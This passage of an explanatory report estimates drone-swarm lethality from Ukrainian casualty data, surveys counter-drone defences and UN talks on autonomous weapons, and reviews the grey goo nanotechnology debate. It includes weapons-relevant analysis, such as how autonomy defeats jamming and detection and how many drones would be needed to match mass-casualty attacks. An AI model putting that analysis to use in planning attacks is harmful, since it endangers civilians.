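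Long-range drones avoid the transport problem but are poorly suited to chasing individuals. According to *Deadly drones* (2025), a bulletin from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU), they can fly hundreds of kilometres and carry larger explosive charges, while most short-range drones have live cameras that let their pilots hit a moving vehicle or a single person. The film's weapon combines that precision with a reach that small drones lack unless someone carries them most of the way.

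Russell writes that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, which could send three instead of one. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. But Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three arrives is only 58%, and it takes nine to raise it above 90%. Identical drones also tend to fail together, because one software flaw or a night of bad weather can affect them all, so sending more improves the odds by less than calculated here.

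Anyone planning such a massacre would also have to prefer drones to the alternatives. On the forum LessWrong, where Choussat's essay is titled *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, one reader objected that people who want to kill civilians at random already have cheaper and simpler ways to do it. This objection is strong for a small group but weaker for a state that wants to threaten a city from a distance without using nuclear weapons, the buyer Choussat worries about most.

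### Deaths per drone in Ukraine

The last term in Russell's formula, deaths per drone launched, is the hardest to know, but the air war over Ukraine allows a rough estimate. On the night of 6–7 September 2025, Russia reportedly launched 810 long-range drones and 13 missiles, the most munitions in any single attack up to then. The attack killed at least five civilians, according to the United Nations in Ukraine. That is about 0.006 deaths per drone, or one death for every 162 drones. The UN did not separate deaths caused by drones from those caused by missiles, so the figure for drones alone may be lower.

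One night is a small sample. HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) attributes 177 civilian deaths in October 2026 to missiles and long-range drones. Owl Insight counted 6,421 long-range drones launched at Ukraine in November. That gives about 0.028 deaths per drone, or one for every 36 drones. This ratio is only a check on the order of magnitude, because the figures come from different months and the deaths again include those caused by missiles. Owl Insight's count is also rough, since it has Ukraine shooting down at least 194 missiles in a month when Russia launched at least 159.

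Drones aimed at people could kill many more than these ratios suggest. Russia sends most of its long-range drones against targets such as power and transport, and people who hear a warning can take shelter. Ukraine also brings down most of the drones. Dividing the 177 deaths by only the 1,137 drones that got through in November raises the ratio to 0.16, or about one death for every six drones. The UN counts only the deaths it can verify, which also lowers the ratio.

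The ratios could also be too high. A long-range drone carries a big enough warhead to kill many people in one apartment building, while a drone the size of those in the film would rarely kill more than one person. Some of the 177 died in missile strikes. People in a city under attack would also soon go indoors, where they would be much harder for small drones to reach.

Short-range drones do hunt individuals, but the UN's count of civilian deaths doesn't show how lethal they are, because pilots aim most of them at soldiers. HRMMU found that short-range drones killed 68 civilians in October 2026. On one day that month, Russia used more than 10,000 attack drones, nearly all of which must have been short-range. The whole month's 68 deaths amount to fewer than one for every 140 short-range drones used on that day alone. Choussat puts drones' share of all casualties in the war at 80%. If he is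 anywhere near right, small drones have already killed and wounded a huge number of people, though over several years and usually with a pilot for each drone.

### Compared with nuclear and chemical weapons

The atomic bombs killed 146,000 people at Hiroshima and 80,000 at Nagasaki, according to Mind Matters. Chemical weapons have killed far fewer people in any one attack. The deadliest chemical attack on civilians, Iraq's 1988 attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, killed up to about 5,000 by the usual estimates. The Ukrainian ratios give a rough idea of how many drones an attacker would need to kill as many people as the atomic bombs or the Halabja attack did.

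| Deaths per drone | Where the ratio comes from | Drones to match Halabja | Drones to match Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | One night in September 2025 | 810,000 | 24 million |
| 0.028 | Deaths in October 2026, launches in November | 180,000 | 5.3 million |
| 0.16 | The same, counting only drones that got through | 32,000 | 940,000 |

Launching 5.3 million drones would take almost 69 years at the rate Russia launched long-range drones in November. Even the lowest figure for matching Hiroshima's toll, 940,000 drones, assumes that defenders stop none of them. One aircraft delivered the Hiroshima bomb and most victims had no time to react, whereas a drone attack would last long enough for people to hide and defenders to respond. Every drone that failed would also lower the toll.

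Chemical weapons are the closer comparison. Choussat notes that they are difficult to spread over a whole city, and drones would not depend on the wind. Russia now uses about 8,800 attack drones of all kinds a day. At that rate, it would use 32,000 in less than four days and 180,000 in about three weeks. A state with that kind of industry could build enough drones to kill as many people as the Halabja chemical attack, though it would still have to work out how to transport them and make them autonomous. A terrorist group is much further from being able to do this. Even 32,000 drones is about 2,500 times as many as the 13 that attacked the Russian base in Syria.

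## Can drone swarms be stopped, and do any rules restrain them?

Defenders can already bring down most of the drones in a large attack if they have prepared for it and see it coming. They do much worse when an attack surprises them, and no country could protect everyone in a large city from small drones. The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon, but no treaty deals with them specifically. In November 2026 governments agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

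### How defenders stop drones

| Defence | What it needs | Published cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A drone that relies on a pilot's radio link or on satellite positioning | Very little per drone | No effect on a drone that relies on neither |
| Interceptor drones | Early warning and usually a skilled pilot | About $2,500 each for some Ukrainian models | At least one interceptor for each attacker |
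| Guns | A clear view and a target within a few kilometres | Cheap ammunition | Each gun protects a small area |
| Missiles | Radar and a large stock | About $4 million for the newest Patriot missile | Factories make too few for mass attacks |
| Microwave weapons, which disrupt or burn out electronics | Electric power and a clear path to the drone | About 10 pence a shot for a British model | A reach of about a kilometre for that model |
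| Lasers | Clear air and a few seconds on each target | About £10 a shot for a British model | One target at a time, and poor results in fog |
| Nets | Knowing what the drones will attack | Cheap material | They protect only what is underneath |

Britain's defence ministry published the two prices per shot, which leave out the cost of the weapons. In 2025 it agreed to pay £316 million for warship lasers.

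Price matters because an attacker can try to exhaust the defenders. Estimates for the Shahed-type drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities mostly fall between $20,000 and $50,000, so a Patriot missile costs at least 80 times as much as its target. It may still be worth firing one to save a power station, but Lockheed Martin made only about 600 of the newest Patriot missiles in 2025, and Russia launched more than ten times that many long-range drones in November 2026. An interceptor drone costs a small fraction of what a Shahed does. But the tiny drones in *Slaughterbots* would cost perhaps $200 each, so even an interceptor drone would cost more than its target.

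Microwave weapons could change this, because one pulse can disable every drone in the beam. The American company Epirus said its weapon knocked out 49 drones at once in August 2025. That was a demonstration on a military range, so it is weak evidence of how well the weapon would work against an enemy who had planned for it.

Prepared defenders have stopped a large share of long-range drones. When Iran launched about 170 of them at Israel in April 2024, along with missiles, the Israeli military said none of the drones reached Israel. The drones had to fly for hours, and American, British and Jordanian forces helped to shoot them down. Ukraine's air force said it stopped 747 of the 810 drones in the September 2025 attack, or 92%. Owl Insight's figure for November 2026 is 82%. Militaries have reasons to overstate their success, so the true rates may be lower. Even at 82%, 1,800 drones would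 get through in an attack with 10,000, and probably more, because crews run out of ammunition.

These rates also come from drones that give defenders plenty of warning, whereas a small drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in two minutes.

### What autonomy does to jamming

A jammer drowns out signals that a drone needs. A drone that steers by stored images of the ground and picks its own target needs neither satellites nor a pilot, so there is no useful signal to jam. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia had no operator link to jam.

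Autonomy also makes drones harder to detect. Many detectors pick up the radio traffic between a drone and its pilot, so they miss a drone that sends no signals. Defenders then have to rely on radar, cameras or microphones. According to the American general James Hecker, Ukraine had put up nearly 10,000 acoustic sensors by mid-2024. These mainly pick up the loud engines of long-range drones, and small electric drones are much quieter.

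Jamming still has some value against a true swarm. Drones generally have to communicate to coordinate, and a jammer that breaks their links makes them act separately. They would then waste more attacks on targets that others had already hit, but they could still kill people.

### Defending a base and defending a city

An air base covers a few square kilometres. Its commanders can keep civilians away, put aircraft under shelters and fire guns without much worry about where the bullets land. In a city, bullets and wreckage fall on residents, and buildings hide low-flying drones from radar and block lasers and microwaves.

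The British microwave weapon has a range of up to a kilometre, so one can cover at most about 3.1 square kilometres. Kyiv covers about 840 square kilometres and would therefore need at least 270 of them, even if no buildings got in the way. Nets couldn't cover a whole capital either. Ukraine has hung them over roads near the front and over streets in Kherson, where soldiers and residents know which routes Russian pilots watch.

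Even a defended base is vulnerable if an attack comes from where its defenders don't expect it. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones launched from inside Russia. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Distance had been a large part of the bases' protection, but it did not help against drones launched nearby. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought at most 20 were hit and about ten destroyed, which would still be a serious loss, since many were bombers that Russia no longer builds.

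Spiderweb is good evidence that a small number of cheap drones can do great damage by surprise, but weaker evidence that a swarm could carry out a massacre. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot and that the operation took more than 18 months to prepare. The targets were large, parked and in known places. By the lowest estimate above, matching the death toll at Halabja would take 32,000 drones, more than 250 times as many as Spiderweb used, and the attacker would have to get them into position without anyone noticing.

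### What governments decided in Geneva

Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. Members add a separate protocol for each type of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them.

CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia has done this over procedure as well as substance. It refused to confirm the rules for the 2024 annual meeting unless the other members restricted observers, and the meeting had to go ahead informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). At the review conference that opened on 16 November 2026, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and members never adopted one.

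日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese article based on the conference documents, compares the governments' very different proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Another proposal set a deadline of 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could apply such a document at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

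The decision came early on Saturday 21 November, after a night of concessions by the states that wanted a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened. At about two in the morning, the draft called on members to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty, but the adopted text supports his account of the result, since it does not contain the word "negotiate".

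Under that text, a group of government experts will meet for ten days a year and draft an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group will report in 2028 and recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The text lists a binding protocol among the outcomes on which the experts must advise, although *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report that the decision did not mention a legally binding instrument. But the experts also work by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block their recommendation too.

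Other accounts differ mainly in tone. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The result is some progress, because the experts' previous task, set in 2023, was only to list possible elements of an instrument, and now they have to write one. But it is a small step, since they have two years and there is no agreement on whether their work will be binding.

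### Who wanted a treaty

The conference text doesn't name the states that objected, so the best official record is a vote from a few weeks earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution urging CCW members to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained.

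Support for a binding treaty is narrower than that vote suggests, because a country can favour negotiations and still want a voluntary document. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules in Geneva. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts. Even so, the number of countries that said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

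The experts have at least agreed on a definition. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The version they adopted in September 2026 excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Terminal guidance would therefore fall outside the definition. The strike on Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify, because people chose the petrol station while the software reportedly looked for the tanks.

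The September text also says that states should keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit where, for how long and against what they operate, and be able to switch them off where feasible. It adds that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC complained that this mostly restates existing law. It wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those with unpredictable behaviour, but the experts agreed on neither. A ban on weapons that target people would cover the swarm scenario most directly.

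### National rules

The main American policy is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the Geneva talks, explains that under the directive, weapons should let personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. A 2023 revision requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exemptions for some defensive systems and waivers for urgent military need.

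The United States therefore restricts autonomous weapons but does not forbid them. The Pentagon's Swarm Forge trials, in which a commander confirms each target, are stricter than the directive requires. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Stanciuc notes. Under presidents of both parties, American diplomats have preferred voluntary rules. They proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021, as SpaceWar's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported.

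Other governments have set their own limits. Japan said in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that work with no human involvement. A country at war can quickly drop a limit it set for itself, since it answers to nobody else for it. Ukrainian officials have already discussed relaxing their ban on drones that choose human targets.

### Would a ban work?

Stuart Russell and other campaigners argue that a treaty would stop arms companies from mass-producing autonomous weapons, and so keep the weapons away from the people most likely to use them for massacres. The usual reply is that nobody could enforce it, because hobby drones, cameras and small computers are on sale everywhere, and software determines whether a drone needs human permission to attack. The American government also worries that a treaty would put the countries that obey it at a disadvantage (Breaking Defense,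 2023).

Chemical weapons raised the same problem of ordinary ingredients. The 1993 convention deals with it by banning a purpose, so chlorine is legal for treating water but illegal as a weapon, and inspectors visit chemical plants. By July 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. The treaty didn't stop Syria, which joined in 2013 and went on to attack its own people with sarin and chlorine. But no chemical attack since the treaty took effect in 1997 has killed as many people as Halabja. The treaty isn't the only reason, because armies had found gas to be of limited use against troops with protective equipment and gave up little by renouncing it. Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, and an army would lose much more by giving up a more effective kind.

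Landmines are the closer comparison, since they are cheap, easy to make and useful to armies. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Even so, legal trade in them almost ended, and the treaty's members destroyed more than 55 million mines. The yearly Landmine Monitor recorded over 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. By 2024 the figure was above 6,000 again. Wars and homemade mines caused much of the rise. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty in late 2025 and early 2026.

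On that record, a ban would probably reduce factory production and open sales without ending use. This would matter most for armed groups, which can assemble a few dozen drones themselves but would have to buy thousands. It would do little to restrain a government that stays outside the treaty and already makes drones by the million. Drones would also be harder to inspect than mines. As with the Kargu-2, inspectors couldn't tell from a drone's appearance whether a person has to approve its targets, and its owner could remove that requirement with a software update after the inspection.

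The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) answers pessimists by pointing out that governments agreed on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and against biological weapons at the height of the Cold War. But the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. That treaty shows that rivals can agree on a ban, but also that a ban is worth little without inspections.

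Landmines also offer a precedent for changing the forum. When CCW members could agree only to restrict mines in 1996, Canada moved the talks elsewhere, and 122 states signed a ban the following year. Løvold thinks states serious about regulating autonomous weapons now have to do the same. They could then write real prohibitions without a Russian or American veto, but these would bind only the states that joined. For this reason, Japan has argued that the countries with the most advanced technology need to be part of any agreement.

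## How were self-replicating nanomachines supposed to consume the world?

In the original "grey goo" scenario, self-replicating nanomachines would keep doubling and could consume all life within days, whereas a drone attack is limited to the drones already built. The arithmetic of doubling is correct, but it leaves out fuel, raw materials, travel and heat. Accounting for these probably raises the time needed to months, unless the machines waste far less energy than any known design would. Eric Drexler, the engineer who first described the danger, later concluded that useful nanotechnology does not require self-replicating machines, which makes an accident unlikely and leaves deliberate construction as the main worry.

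### What a machine needs in order to copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication in the late 1940s. A machine that builds things from a plan can copy itself only if it has a plan of itself. But if the plan is part of the machine, it must seemingly contain a plan of the plan, and so on forever.

Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, avoided this by using the plan twice. His machine has a builder that makes whatever the plan describes, a copier that duplicates the plan without interpreting it, and a controller. The plan describes only these three parts. It doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it. The controller first has the builder follow the plan to make a new builder, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the plan, puts the duplicate inside the new machine and releases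 the machine.

Von Neumann compared the instructions to genes, and living cells do work in roughly this way. He also thought that a machine needed a minimum level of complexity to copy itself, and that below this level it could only build things simpler than itself.

He assumed a supply of ready-made parts, whereas a machine that consumed forests would have to make its own parts from wood. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-copying machines, compares his design to a Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego, and notes that he left out fuel, energy and repair.

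### Drexler's assembler

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined fitting all this into something smaller than a cell. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his description of the molecular assembler, which looks like a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a molecular tape, whose bumps determine how the arm moves and which tool it uses. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm puts them in place, where chemical reactions bond them to the unfinished structure.

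Drexler estimated that a complete replicator, with several arms and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and he assumed a billion to be safe. Some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, so he supposed the machine could place a million atoms a second. At that rate, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

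At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, a single machine would become about 68.7 billion (2³⁶) in ten hours. If the machines were made of carbon, they would together weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. But they would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours, as much as all life on Earth after 30, and more than the Earth itself after 39.

The last figure is impossible because Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals and can keep doubling only until they run out. But he feared that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The danger would also be hard to notice until late. If nothing slowed the replicators down, they would have consumed only about a thousandth of all living matter with ten doublings, or less than three hours, to go.

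### What would slow the doubling down

The first systematic attempt to work out the limits was *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, started with a smaller machine than Drexler's, made of about 70 million atoms, mostly in diamond-like carbon structures. He estimated that it could copy itself in about 100 seconds and, if nothing stopped it, convert the carbon in all living things in a little over two hours.

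The nanomachines would have to consume living matter, which is about 23% carbon and also supplies energy. Ordinary rock contains very little of either. Even living matter is short of some elements the machines would need. The designs Freitas looked at had a proportion of sulphur 19 to 41 times that of the human body. Waiting for enough sulphur could increase the copying time from 100 seconds to more than an hour, though a different design might need less sulphur.

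Travel would slow the machines down too. Carried by the wind, they would take about a month to spread around the world from one place, but could do so in about six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced places. So distance would do much more to contain a laboratory accident than a planned attack.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. Building things out of molecules releases energy, and Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Faster replicators would heat their surroundings more, eventually boiling the water in the material they were consuming. Slower ones would stay cooler but give people more time to find them. Freitas estimated that replicators slow enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would need about 20 months to finish.

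The sum is easy to check. Freitas put the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. At 100 MJ per kilogram, converting it would release 5 × 10²³ joules. In his simple model, an Earth that is 4°C warmer gives off about 10¹⁶ watts more heat to space:

5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months

Freitas is inconsistent about what the 20 months cover. His abstract gives that time for the whole process, but one of his tables gives it for the final doubling alone. If the table is right, the whole heat-limited stage would last more than three years by his own rule. The division above supports the abstract.

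A bigger problem is that 20 months is probably too long. Drexler's 100 MJ was for each kilogram of finished machine, and Freitas expected only about 23% of living matter to end up as machine. By Freitas's figures, wood contains about 19 MJ per kilogram, so replicators living on it could not release 100 MJ from each kilogram. Either correction alone brings the total heat down to about 10²³ joules and the time to about four months, which is still far longer than two hours. The heat would also be hard to miss, because 10¹⁶ watts is about 20 watts for every square metre of the planet, more than ten times the rate at which the Earth is now gaining heat.

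All this depends heavily on how much energy the machines waste. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory, if nearly every chemical step were reversible. Freitas calculated the shortest possible time for the final doubling in both cases.

| Warming | Final doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
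| 92°C, when water boils | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The corrections above would shorten these times severalfold, but the gap between the columns would remain. Freitas knew of no design that could reach the lower figure. He also doubted that early nanomachines would be much more efficient than living things, which, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 MJ to fix a kilogram of carbon. His doubt is a reasonable guess about engineering rather than a law of nature.

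Replicators could avoid overheating by working very slowly, but then plants would grow back. Freitas estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter every year to outpace regrowth.

### What Freitas assumed

Freitas assumed that someone could build the machine, which many chemists dispute. He also assumed that its heat would stay near the ground. The oceans could absorb all the energy in living matter and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree, but he argued that the heat wouldn't reach them quickly because air conducts it poorly. He acknowledged that his model of the air is crude. If winds and water carried the heat away faster than he thought, the replicators would be harder to spot from space.

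His most reassuring conclusion, that every scenario he examined would allow early detection and an effective defence, has the weakest support. He considered machines that would first grow on the seabed or bare rock and attack living things later. These would be slow or easy to detect. Those on rock would need at least 2.6 years of sunlight to match the mass of all life. But he also described "gray dust", airborne machines that would use sunlight and gases from the air. He calculated that they could go from blocking 1% of sunlight, which instruments could already detect, to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours.

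That calculation ignores the time the dust would need to spread. Freitas also thought such machines would be very difficult to make, and he hoped that better dust monitors could find them much earlier. Still, three and a half hours would be too little time to respond unless a defence were already in place. Freitas proposed a fleet of other nanomachines, launched from a million sites, that would drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere. These defensive machines would be unable to copy themselves, but nobody has built either kind. Freitas and Merkle report that Bill Joy, whose essay had prompted much of this discussion, called any such shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

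Readers who took nanotechnology seriously also had doubts. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate but had "a number of concerns". Another member of the same mailing list replied that the battles in Freitas's paper were too simple to resemble a real arms race, and expected nanotechnology to produce better jet fighters and large numbers of nuclear weapons long before anyone could attack the biosphere with it. Developing nanotechnology might therefore be unsafe even if Freitas was right in every detail.

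### Accident or attack

In 1986 Drexler warned mainly about accidents. Freitas thought an accident highly unlikely, because a machine that could consume many kinds of living matter would be very hard to design. He expected the greatest near-term danger to come from simpler replicators that consumed one uniform material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in roads. These could do a lot of damage without ending life on Earth.

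Drexler had by then changed his plans. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, he recalls that further study showed tiny self-copying assemblers to be "needlessly complex and inefficient" (Drexler, 2006). In 1992 he proposed nanofactories instead, machines that might sit on a desk and turn simple chemicals into products. He thought a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products within hours. If it could also make the parts of another factory, the number of factories could still keep doubling, but only where people supplied power and prepared chemicals.

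Chris Phoenix and Drexler developed this argument in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). Their factories would have no ability to move about, live on natural resources or change gradually through mutation. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, listed five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny package:

- moving through the environment
- keeping out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light with a shell
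- carrying a full set of blueprints and the computers to read them
- breaking down whatever it finds into usable ingredients
- building new machines from those ingredients

The small fabricators inside a nanofactory would need only the last of these. If someone removed or unplugged them, they would stop working and would not start gathering their own raw materials.

The center concluded that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident. That conclusion is too strong because it depends on people choosing the safe design. Freitas and Merkle concede that a safe version of a technology does not stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Freitas also thought a replicator might emerge without anyone designing it in detail, through experiments that deliberately evolve machines able to forage for themselves. In 2000 he called for an immediate international moratorium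 on such experiments with physical machines, but not on computer simulations.

Deliberately built grey goo is harder to rule out, since physics does not obviously forbid it. But it is unclear who would want to build it. An army would gain little from a weapon that also consumed its own country, and a company could not sell it. The center thought that grey goo might still appeal to blackmailers, or to the kind of hobbyist who releases computer viruses. Phoenix and Drexler expected other nanotechnology weapons to be easier to build and to attract more money. They still wanted to ban building anything that resembled a dangerous self-copying nanomachine.

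Drexler had other reasons for playing down the scenario. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a newspaper article about the paper, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition. He also had a research programme to defend, and he believed that grey goo had helped to make molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in the United States. His interest in the outcome is a reason for caution, but the case against accidents doesn't depend on trusting him, because anyone can see that a machine without a way to feed itself cannot replicate out of control.

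### The British assessment of 2004

In 2003, remarks by the Prince of Wales led to banner headlines in Britain about nanorobots turning the planet into grey goo. That year the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, commissioned the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the risks of nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (July 2004), treated self-replicating machines as too remote a prospect for regulators to worry about.

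The working group was more concerned about materials already on the market. *Nanotechnology* (Ryan, 2004), an account by one of its members, explains that inhaled nanoparticles can reach the bloodstream and the brain, and that nobody knew whether this was harmful. Carbon nanotubes had some similarities to asbestos fibres. The group recommended a new research centre to study these dangers, and wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals even when the same substance was already used in bulk form. It saw no need for a special regulator, and no justification for the moratorium on nanotechnology research that some environmental groups wanted.

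The working group judged how soon the self-replicating machines in the grey goo scenario might arrive, given what laboratories could do in 2004. Whether chemistry allows anyone to build them at all is a separate question, which Drexler had spent the previous year debating in public with Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry.

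## Can self-replicating nanomachines be built at all?

Nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine like those in the grey goo scenario, or a general-purpose molecular assembler, but nobody has shown that either is physically impossible. In the most advanced published experiments, from 2026, a Canadian company used mechanical force to place 18 carbon atoms on a silicon surface, two at a time, at 4 degrees above absolute zero. A single assembler arm would contain a few million atoms.

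### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, which are hollow, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He was a leading promoter of nanotechnology and had entered the field after reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991. But in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would never arrive.

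Smalley argued that a robot arm adding an atom to a structure would also disturb the neighbouring atoms, because the electrons that hold one atom in place respond to all the others nearby. He reasoned that the robot would need another arm to control each neighbour. The arms are made of atoms too, so they wouldn't all fit into the space where they had to work, which is about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which the atoms at the end of an arm would bond to the atom they were carrying, so the arm often couldn't release it in the right spot. He concluded that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world".

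Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, contains this letter and three more between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His assembler would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the right place. The atoms within the molecule would need no fingers because they would already be bonded to one another. He compared this to enzymes, which speed up reactions in living cells, and to ribosomes, which build proteins. Both bring molecules together precisely without fingers.

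### Chemistry without water

Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the robot would get its enzymes and what it could build with them. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water. Living things produce wood, flesh and bone, but they can't make steel or a silicon crystal. A replicator that relied on enzymes would share many of the weaknesses of living things. One that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that Smalley said had "eluded us for centuries".

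Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Their conveyors and arms would keep molecules from meeting by accident, leaving few chances for wrong reactions. He expected each device to carry out about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1. If a reaction gave the wrong product, he said, engineers would change the conditions or build something else. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

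The physicist Richard Jones doubted that Drexler's approach would work but thought a central part of Smalley's argument was wrong. Jones (2004), in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, noted that this part of the argument would also rule out ordinary chemistry, since chemists routinely get the product they want without fingers guiding the molecules in the flask. He compared the possible arrangements of the atoms to a landscape in which height stands for energy. The starting molecules lie in one valley and the products in another, and the molecules nearly always cross by the lowest pass because every other route is much higher. Fixing one of the molecules to a surface leaves fewer ways for the reaction to go wrong. Smalley was also wrong to think that enzymes work only in water, since chemists had been using them in almost dry solvents for about two decades.

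So Smalley refuted a kind of assembler that Drexler did not propose, and did not prove that precise chemistry without water must fail. Drexler had detailed calculations, but no experiment in which a machine built anything this way. Enzymes and ribosomes are good evidence that molecular machines can position molecules, but they are soft and usually work in water, while Drexler wanted dry machines made of materials like diamond.

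### Heat and sticky surfaces

Jones's own objections were about how matter behaves at very small scales. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he explained that heat makes every small object shake and that surfaces attract each other strongly. Water molecules would constantly knock a tiny submarine about, its parts would flex, and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched. Drexler's machines would have to resist this shaking and attraction, while living cells make use of both, for example when proteins fold into shape.

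Drexler's answer to the shaking was to use very stiff materials. Physicists can estimate how far a part typically moves from its temperature and stiffness:

typical movement = √(Boltzmann's constant × temperature ÷ stiffness)

At room temperature, thermal motion would move the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre about 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the arm could aim at a particular atom. The tip of an arm a hundred times less stiff would move about 0.2 nanometres and would often miss.

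Jones (2006), in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, accepted that Drexler had calculated this correctly for the tip of one arm, but wasn't sure that was enough, because everything the arm was attached to would be shaking too. A reply to the LessWrong forum post *The hard limits of hard nanotech* objected that microscopes already position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. They do, but microscopes are large, heavy instruments, while the assembler arm described in MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* is only 100 nanometres long and has roughly 100 moving parts.

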